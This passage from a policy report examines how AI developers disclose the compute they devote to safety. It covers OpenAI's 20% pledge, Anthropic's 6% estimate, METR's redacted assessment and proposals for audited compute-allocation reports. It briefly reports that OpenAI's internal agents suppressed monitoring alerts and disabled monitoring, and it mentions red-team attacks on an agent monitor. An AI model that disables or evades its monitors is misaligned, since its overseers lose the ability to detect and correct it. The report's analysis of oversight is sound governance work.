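The Charity Commission for England and Wales asks trustees to promptly report serious incidents, including major losses of money and harm to the people a charity helps. It does not normally publish these reports. A charity with income above £25,000 must confirm in its annual return that it has reported every serious incident, and knowingly giving the Commission false information is an offence.

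The system's main weakness is that the regulator often has only the charity's account. In 2011 Oxfam told the Commission about staff misconduct in Haiti. It said no one had alleged abuse of the people it was helping, and did not mention possible sexual crimes involving minors. In 2018 *The Times* reported that Oxfam staff had paid for sex there. Charities then sent the Commission many more incident reports, which suggests that some had been underreporting, although others may have begun reporting minor matters to be safe.

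#### Risks inside AI companies

SB 53's summaries of internal risks have the same weakness, because a developer summarises its own assessment and nobody outside has to check it. The developer can also replace the default three-month schedule with another reasonable one, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree to the change.

When another company is attacked, it can investigate independently. Hugging Face examined its own systems, so OpenAI's account was not the only one. But nobody outside a developer can see what its agents do on its internal network. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The public learned of this because OpenAI published it. A less open developer could have kept it secret unless SB 53's narrow definition applied.

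### Court challenges to compulsory disclosure

Companies have also challenged reporting laws as compelled speech. US courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but are more sceptical of laws that make a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

A 2022 California law required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and how they handled content in them. X, formerly Twitter, sued. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that those provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take a position on controversial questions. California agreed in a settlement not to enforce them.

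Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar argument against California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of the data they use to train generative AI. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win.

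These cases suggest that a law requiring developers to report total chip-hours would be fairly easy to defend as a demand for facts. Requiring them to report the share used for safety would be more vulnerable to challenge, because a developer might object to labelling some of its research as capabilities work. Asking for compute by type of activity, such as training new models, testing them or serving customers, would avoid some of that dispute. A developer could still claim that the breakdown was a trade secret, but giving it only to a regulator would weaken that objection.

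### Federal proposals

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and a future one could replace much of what the states require. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California may let developers report incidents under a federal rule that is at least as strict as its own. New York may do the same, but developers would still have to send the state copies of those reports.

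With a single rule, a developer that operates everywhere would no longer have to decide whether the same event is an incident under several laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds growing agreement on the outlines of AI regulation, but continuing disagreement on key definitions and on who should be covered.

The Trump administration has mostly tried to limit state rules. In a December 2025 executive order, it told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information.

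The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law that goes further than California's SB 53. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the California law gives the government no emergency powers. If a report revealed an imminent catastrophe, federal experts would need the legal authority to respond.

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework the group proposed in October 2026, which would make developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models. At the time, a federal task force led by Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers. The proposal comes closer to covering resources than the state laws, because AI agents now do part of developers' research. But a developer could describe how it uses agents without reporting how much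 compute the agents get or how much of their work is on safety.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from releasing the most advanced models unless they took part in a testing program run by the Department of Energy. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

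## What AI developers have said about the resources they give to safety

No AI law requires developers to report how much they spend on safety, so the public has to rely on what developers choose to disclose. In 2023, OpenAI promised a large share of its compute to safety. In 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of the share of its own compute that it had used for safety, but the estimate covered only one week.

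### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The company promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on the problem.

The words "secured to date" tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, but OpenAI did not say how much that was or how it would spread the promised share over the four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% at first, with most of the compute coming in the last year.

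Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 million chip-hours a year in July 2023, and its total compute then tripled every year.

| How OpenAI could read its promise | Chip-hours over four years | Share of all compute in year 1 | Share in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 80 million | 20% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 20 million | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 20 million | 1% | 0.6% |
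| 20% of all its compute as it grows | 800 million | 20% | 20% |

The interpretation in the last row goes beyond OpenAI's wording, but many readers probably understood the 20% that way. The problem would then get 40 times as much compute as in the two rows above.

Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Those people were anonymous and Fortune had no record of the team's compute, but Leike's public complaint supports their account.

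That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Sam Altman, its chief executive, replied on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as a restatement of the 2023 promise, but it covers far more work. It includes, for example, filters that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, which do little to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence.

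OpenAI had some basis for saying that the compute was never meant for one team, because its 2023 announcement said it expected many teams to contribute. The team's shortage of chips therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could also say that it still has time. Outsiders can't judge whether it has kept the promise without knowing how much compute it had in July 2023 and what it counts towards the 20%.

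### A proposal for one third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), 25 researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a higher figure. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. The one-third figure is a judgement about priorities, and the paper does not derive it from an estimate of what the work would cost.

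Their proposal is for a share of spending, which includes both staff and compute. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on research staff. If safety gets 6% of the compute budget and 15% of the staff budget, it gets $780 million, or 7.8% of the total. Even if every researcher moved to safety, its share would rise only to about 25%. A developer that spends this much of its budget on compute can't reach a third without giving safety much more of it.

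### Anthropic's 6%

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published measures of how much AI contributes to the company's AI development, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

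This looks much lower than the OpenAI pledge or the proposal by Bengio and colleagues, but the three percentages measure different things.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of figure | Promise | Recommendation | Estimate of past use |
| Share | 20% | At least a third | About 6% |
| Share of what | Compute secured by July 2023 | Money for AI research | Compute for AI research |
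| Purpose | Controlling superintelligence | Safety and ethical use | Safety work |
| Period | Four years | Open-ended | One week |

Anthropic's percentage is also a share of research and development compute only, which excludes uses such as serving customers. If a developer used 70% of its compute for research and development, 6% of that would be 4.2% of its total compute.

The result also depends on what counts as safety. For example, a developer could classify the compute for its monitoring systems as either safety work or a cost of running its agents.

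Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6% does not show its total effort on safety, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) by IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. This is a fair point, because a team can spend months studying a trained model and use far less compute than it took to train it. But some safety methods do need a lot of compute, especially if they have to be tested on the largest models. Leike's complaint suggests that OpenAI's team was doing such research.

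A single week is also too short to show what Anthropic normally does. The estimate would be more convincing if an outsider had chosen which past week to use, or if Anthropic had published estimates for several weeks.

EconoTimes also reports that 12% of Anthropic's research compute that week went to AI-driven research and development. As described, the 12% measures automation, not a broader count of safety work. Adding the two percentages could count the same compute twice, because AI agents can do safety research.

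### Measures of automation and oversight

Anthropic rated how much of its AI research Claude does, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from people working without AI to AI working entirely on its own. In August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" is the level just below the top, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous.

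IT之家 describes how Anthropic produced the rating:

1. It collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude evaluator assigned each one a level.

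Using a separate evaluator reduces the risk that Claude confirms its own findings, but two versions of the same model may make the same mistakes. People could check this by rating a random sample of the tasks themselves. A count of tasks also gives little information about their importance, and researchers may still lead most of the important work.

The oversight figures come from two kinds of monitoring. One system checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about 0.002%. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks. People read about 50 of them.

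A low rate of blocked actions could mean that agents seldom try anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses most of what they try. A better test is to attack the monitor and see what gets through. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's agents and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

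Anthropic proposed outside checks on all three measures. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as these. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, and argues that the law should provide for them.

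### METR's assessment

METR had already spent several weeks inside Anthropic when these figures came out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined data on training, compute, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they also saw test scores for models Anthropic had not released, but did not ask to use those models.

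Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and easily graded results, so it may not apply to more open-ended work.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. On this index, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the result was 1.4. The benchmark evidence alone therefore supports some acceleration but not a precise doubling. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish.

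Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal Slack polls. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the chips to run it.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half once the compute used for experiments is taken into account. His argument uses this model:

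- Research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.
- If AI doubles the work researchers can do and research compute stays the same, progress is 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast.
- If the company also doubles its research compute, progress is twice as fast.

A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more compute. Tadepalli credits the part of the acceleration that comes from this added compute to compute, though AI may have prompted the purchase. Figures covering a longer period on how Anthropic divided its compute would help to show how much its research compute had grown.

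### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor compares the speed of research with what it would be without AI, while METR's doubling compares Anthropic's progress with its own past. News outlets repeated the claim, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

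METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the report's indicators that the acceleration was 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

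The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic leaned towards a lower number. But it would also have been true if the speedup were 1.2. A year's research takes ten months at 1.2 times the normal speed and about six at 1.97 times. Readers could not tell which figure was closer to the truth, or that Anthropic thought the real one might be above 2. Anthropic could have made both clear by publishing the estimate with its range.

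The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for the risk that AI speeds up its own development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

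Under California's SB 53, Anthropic could defend the public sentence as a reasonable statement made in good faith, because the wording matched the company's central estimate. An accurate statement can still leave readers with the wrong impression, as when the charities quoted a combined ratio for cash and donated medicines.

METR had found a simpler mistake in Anthropic's February report, which used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

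### Redactions by the company under review

The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic remove any information that was not already public. METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

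METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow research down, and forecasts for future models. METR kept control of its conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement more than METR would have liked.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Anthropic would not give the committee the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

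The worry about helping competitors is reasonable. Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, and publishing a list of Anthropic's most effective methods could speed it up. But that is a weaker reason to refuse a parliamentary committee, which could have read the material in private, although every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the missing material would help a competitor and how much was merely awkward. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), so it had a financial interest in the report's contents.

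Even critics of the redactions may prefer this arrangement to no report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were needed to get the assessment. He also thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

Auditors don't publish their working papers either, but they follow published standards and can be sued for careless work. Readers of METR's report have to rely more on METR's reputation and independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

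Anthropic has described somewhat more limited powers over its embedded evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company cannot veto reports by the METR staff it hosts but can require narrow redactions. How much the public learns will depend on how Anthropic interprets "narrow".

### The check that METR did not finish

METR neither confirmed nor disputed that 6% of research compute went to safety. It had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny.

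METR did see data on training compute and headcount, but it used them to study the speed of progress. To confirm the safety share, METR would have had to decide which projects counted as safety and check how much compute each used. Anthropic could have let METR publish a single percentage while keeping the details of those projects secret, so the case for confidentiality is weaker here than for its training methods. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, have since proposed that auditors check such percentages against companies' records of their computing jobs.

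## Proposals for audited reports of compute use

An auditor can check a figure like Anthropic's 6% only if the company has recorded the purpose of each computing job. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed that frontier developers keep such records and publish totals from them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argued for regular, externally audited reports of how a developer used its compute, which the group calls verified compute allocation disclosures. A week later Dean and Larsen described four steps for producing one. The developer logs every job, classifies the jobs and adds them up, and publishes the totals, and then an auditor verifies them.

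The group wants companies to delay more capable models, which it calls pacing, mainly by limiting the compute they use for capabilities work. Lifland argues that almost any plan for pacing needs these disclosures. Suppose a law made developers wait three months before using a new model in their own research. To confirm that a developer was waiting, an inspector would have to account for all its chips, because any chips left out could be running the model.

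The AI Futures Project had already proposed compute requirements in August in *How to pace the US frontier*, which warned that a plan based on risk assessments would hold up less well under a malicious or incompetent government because these assessments are subjective. Hours of chip use are less subjective, but someone still has to decide what the chips were used for.

### A record of every job

A job is any piece of work that runs on a developer's chips, such as a training run, an experiment or an answer to a customer. Each log entry would give the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours, along with details that depend on the type of work.

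| Type of work | What else the log would record |
|---|---|
| Research | Who owns the job, its code and data, the AI agent that started it, and any jobs or agents it started |
| Serving customers | The account, the model, the amount of text, the transcript if the company keeps one, and whether any of it feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The same, plus any AI research jobs that the model launched |
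| Monitoring | Who owns the job, the model, the amount of text, and which work it is monitoring |

The log records links between jobs because agents now start experiments themselves. If a researcher asks an agent to improve a training method and the agent launches 200 experiments, the log links all 200 to that request, so an auditor can classify them together.

A developer's record of its compute use is much better than the record most charities have of their staff's time. The developer's software has to assign each job to particular chips, so it can also record the hours automatically. The software cannot record the purpose so easily, because the same code might serve a safety experiment or a capabilities experiment.

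### Adding up different chips

Because newer chips are faster, Dean and Larsen would convert all chip-hours into a single unit, such as equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. If a developer gave its safety team 10 million hours on old chips and its capabilities teams 60 million hours on new ones, the unconverted hours would overstate the safety team's share of compute.

| How much work a new chip does in an hour | Safety, in old-chip hours | Capabilities, in old-chip hours | Safety share |
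|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as equal to an old chip | 10 million | 60 million | 14.3% |
| Twice as much | 10 million | 120 million | 7.7% |
| Three times as much | 10 million | 180 million | 5.3% |

The first row is misleading, but choosing between the other two is harder, because a new chip may be three times as fast at one kind of job and twice as fast at another. Dean and Larsen would require developers to publish their conversion ratios. Readers could then spot an implausible ratio, but they would also need the hours for each type of chip to redo the calculation.

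The developer also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines, broken machines and new racks that aren't in use yet. The categories then add up to all of the developer's compute, and an auditor can compare that total with the chips the developer owns or rents.

Idle chips can change the other percentages even when no team's use of compute has changed. If a new data centre raised idle compute from 7% to 20% of the total, a safety team that used 4% before would now use 3.4% with the same number of chips. Safety's share of research compute would stay the same, so it is the better figure to follow over time.

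### How relabelling changes the result

Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a finished disclosure.

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

They count the 2% towards capabilities, which raises the capabilities total to 66%. "Other research" is work that does little to make models more capable, such as most safety research. It makes up 4 of the 68 percentage points for research, or 5.9%.

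Suppose the developer relabels some of its capabilities research without changing what anyone does.

| Points relabelled | Capabilities research | Other research | Other research as a share of all research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 63% | 5% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 60% | 8% | 11.8% |
| 8 | 56% | 12% | 17.6% |

Relabelling four percentage points of capabilities compute as other research doubles the share of other research but lowers the capabilities share by only a sixteenth. The charity that subtracted its telemarketer's fee raised its program ratio from 58% to 69%, which is proportionally much less than a doubling, because program spending was already most of its total.

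If a law required developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety, they would have more reason to relabel other work as safety. Chinese firms did something similar when they relabelled other costs as research to qualify for a tax cut.

Counting safeguard classifiers as safety work also raises safety's share, without any relabelling, to 8 points out of 72, or 11.1%. Because the disclosure lists classifiers separately, readers can see that the increase comes from a different definition and not from more research.

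### What counts as capabilities work

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that is meant to pass three tests:

- Limiting the compute for capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress.
- This should remain true even if companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid the label.
- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

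A simple definition of capabilities work would include everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they think companies should be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because letting outsiders use the models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore exempt some activities, including "narrow" safety work and "narrow" product development. "Other research" could then include some product work, so even an accurate figure for it might overstate safety research.

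Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because they would much rather misclassify harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They also think it hardly matters how a company classifies work that uses very little compute.

The table shows how these rules would probably apply to some hard cases. The first two rows involve interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model works internally.

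| Work | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An interpretability study finds flaws in the training data, and the company uses the result to train a better model | Capabilities | It improves training |
| An interpretability study explains why a model deceives people, using few chips | Other research | It has little effect on capabilities, and a mistake would barely change the totals |
| Training a model to follow instructions more reliably | Capabilities | The model becomes more useful as well as safer |
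| Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon | Other research, unless the tests become training material | Measuring an ability does not by itself improve it |

The first two studies could begin as the same project, and nobody may know for months whether the findings will improve training. The developer could classify the project as other research in good faith and be wrong. Unless it then corrected its earlier reports, readers would never learn that the safety figure had included work that made the next model more capable.

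Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", but allow other research to have minimal effects. An auditor would need to know how small an effect must be to count as minimal.

Counting doubtful work as capabilities makes sense for enforcing a limit on capabilities research, but it gives a low estimate of safety research. If 6 of the 64 capabilities points in the example served both purposes, counting them as safety would raise the safety share from 5.9% to 14.7%. A limit could also discourage dual-purpose work, because it would compete for the same allowance as research that only makes models more capable.

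Westover and Sheffield suggest that regulators could drop the exemption for narrow safety work if the definition proves too hard to apply. That would make the limit easier to enforce, but the report would no longer show how much compute went to safety research.

### A report every two weeks

Dean and Larsen suggest that developers publish their totals every two weeks. A single two-week figure could mislead, but 26 consecutive reports would cover the whole year, so a developer could not report only a flattering period, and readers could average the figures.

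Each report would explain how the developer made its estimate and how the auditor checked it. It would also estimate the error rate and list the discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Charities filing Form 990 don't have to estimate how wrong their expense split might be.

The report would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside the capabilities category, chosen at random. A project that used twice as much compute would be twice as likely to appear. This is a good way to look for relabelling, because a company trying to hide capabilities work would put it in one of these other categories.

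| Share of the sampled category that is really capabilities work | Chance that 30 random choices miss all of it |
|---|---|
| 50%, as after relabelling four points in the example | About one in a billion |
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 2% | 55% |

If a company relabelled work on a large scale, the sample would therefore almost certainly include some of it. But the auditor might not recognise it from the description, because a developer could mention only the safety benefits of a project that served two purposes. The auditor would need to compare the descriptions with the code and data in the log.

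Dean and Larsen want developers to face penalties for false statements in the reports. They would first have developers publish the reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or under a regulation with larger penalties. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures themselves, for fear of signing something false. But executives could still lie, or employees could deceive them.

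### What an auditor could confirm

According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see was used as the developer says and that the developer has no other compute.

The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) argues that compute is easier to verify than most aspects of AI development, because it is measurable and only a few companies have large amounts of it. The paper lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that people can verify now or in the near future. Auditors could confirm the amount from outside evidence such as purchase records and cloud bills. Cloud providers can also tell whether a job trains a model or runs one, so they could confirm part of the allocation.

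*Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), by the forum writer David (in Somerville), says the technical tools for verification are not ready to deploy. It is about treaties between countries that would have reason to cheat and might not admit each other's inspectors. An auditor inside a company, with access to its logs, could do without some of those tools if the company did not tamper with the logs.

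Dean and Larsen accept that the four steps alone would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a strict limit would have a strong reason to cheat. The main weaknesses are that the company could use compute outside the audit or put capabilities work in the wrong category. They recommend that each report include an explicit statement that neither has happened, which would make a false report easier to punish.

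The paper argues that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. This estimate assumes that developers accept the measures and that the measures work as intended. Nobody has yet tested the system, and the paper expresses only limited confidence in any given detail of its proposal.

Even if the estimate is right, an error of that size matters much more for small figures than for large ones. If the estimate means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities might be using 21%. In the example, six points is more than the entire share for other research. If the estimate means 6% of the capabilities figure, the error in the example is about four points, enough to double the reported share for other research.

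Dean and Larsen also give an example of a developer that has moved compute away from capabilities. The share for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, while customers get 51% and other research gets 11%. An audit with a 6% error could confirm a fall that large, but not a rise in safety research from 4% to 6%.

### Objections

#### Trade secrets

A competitor could learn from the totals, for example, when a developer had begun a large training run. The project descriptions might reveal more. Daniel Tan suspects that AI companies have a store of alignment research they can never publish, because it is too close to their secret methods for making models more capable.

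Lifland's partial answer is that auditors could verify the figures even if the public did not see them. Private verification would be enough to enforce a limit, but donors' experience with charities suggests why outsiders might also want the figures. The objection is also weaker than it seems when applied to the 30 descriptions, which cover only work outside the capabilities category. If describing a project would help competitors build more capable models, the project probably belongs in that category. Methods for catching misuse are an exception, since publishing them could help people evade them.

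#### Cost

Reviewing the records AI agents leave can be expensive, as METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). METR used AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000 in AI model credits.

If every two-week report cost that much to check, audits would cost $10.4 million a year per developer. A company that spends billions on compute could easily afford this, but a small nonprofit auditor could not. Routine audits should cost less, because an auditor can classify many jobs from the log and read transcripts for only a sample.

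Using AI for the reading creates another problem. Hall and Thompson ask how METR could know that its AI's account of what the other AI had done was true. Dean and Larsen's method has the same weakness, since AI would do some of the classification. People could reclassify a random sample by hand and publish how often their results differed from the AI's.

#### Independence

OpenAI paid for the credits that METR used to investigate it, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). METR also had to ask OpenAI several times to raise the limit on how much text it could process. OpenAI raised it from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, but a less cooperative company could have slowed the investigation by refusing.

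California's SB 813 is meant to produce certified independent verifiers by 2028, and Lifland would like governments to support the auditors. Certification could set standards for auditors' work, but it would do less to ease their fear of losing a client, or access to it, after an unwelcome finding.

Auditors may also fall behind. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Counting chip-hours should change little as models improve, but the definition of capabilities work would need regular updates as developers invent new training methods.

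Outsiders can check little of what developers now publish, which is a reason to require audits even though unaudited reports would be cheaper. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 model developers and found that only 21% were directly verifiable from the information released with them.

#### Whether compute is the right thing to measure

Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a better one. But developers could disclose how they use their compute before anyone agrees on a limit.

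Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Measuring loss does not require anyone to decide which research counts as safety. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could make its models more capable in that stage without changing their pretraining loss. Loss also does not measure safety work, so it could supplement an account of compute but not replace it.

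### What a required share would achieve

Accurate reports would let a government require developers to spend a minimum share of compute on safety, but it would still have to choose the share. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026) proposes 25% once models reach that score on an index of AI capabilities. The figure is based on nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. This is a weak basis, because the cost of making a reactor safe tells us little about how much compute it takes to make an AI model safe.

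*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine the more useful question of who should give up the compute. Gan imagines a company that uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Over 18 months, its AI models progress from automating programming to outperforming top experts. In the economic model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the risk of people permanently losing control of AI.

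In the model, the speed of capabilities research depends on the square root of the compute it gets. If speed is proportional to that square root, moving 25% of capabilities compute to safety would slow capabilities research by about 13%.

| Who gives up the compute | Capabilities | Safety | Customers | Speed of capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 5% | 45% | 100% |
| Customers | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
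| Both equally | 40% | 25% | 35% | 89% |
| Capabilities research | 30% | 25% | 45% | 77% |

The speeds compare research on the same date using an equally capable model. A company could meet a 25% minimum without slowing down if it took the compute from what it uses to serve customers. A government that wanted a slowdown would therefore also need to limit capabilities research.

Gan finds that increasing safety research by cutting services to customers could still greatly reduce the danger of catastrophe. In the main scenario, customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. The policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the assumed starting risk. In both cases, the cumulative risk used to calculate those percentages falls by about half. Allowing cuts to capabilities research as well lowers the 51% figure by less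 than one percentage point.

These results depend on spending more of the safety compute early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. They also depend on whether the compute used for capabilities research can serve customers as soon as that research is finished. If it can, customers lose a lot when the research is delayed, so taking safety compute from customers now does less harm. If it can't, they lose less from a delay, and capabilities research should give up compute too.

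How the company already divides its compute also matters. When capabilities research uses more than 64% of compute, it becomes the cheaper place to take compute from, even if customers could use everything that was freed. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical developer is close to that point. Gan notes that, in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though not necessarily all of it to capabilities research. An audited breakdown would help a government decide which of the two policies suited a particular company.

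The percentages are not forecasts, because Gan assumes the initial chance of catastrophe and models a single company, with a deadline to represent its competitors. The model also assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute used for safety, not the amount. This favours rules based on shares, because in the model a company that doubled its total compute and kept the same safety share would learn no faster.

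In the model, a government loses little by fixing a share before it knows how well safety research works, as long as that research does not also make models more capable. If it does, the loss is harder to predict. Gan also assumes that the reported shares are accurate. A company that met a 25% minimum by relabelling 20 percentage points of capabilities research would report the same share as one that had moved the chips to safety research, but its chance of catastrophe would still be 75%.

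## Which AI measures are hardest to manipulate

A developer could meet a required share of safety research by relabelling other research as safety work, so governments need to know which figures are hard to distort before they attach rewards to any of them. The charity and AI cases suggest six questions to ask about a reported figure.

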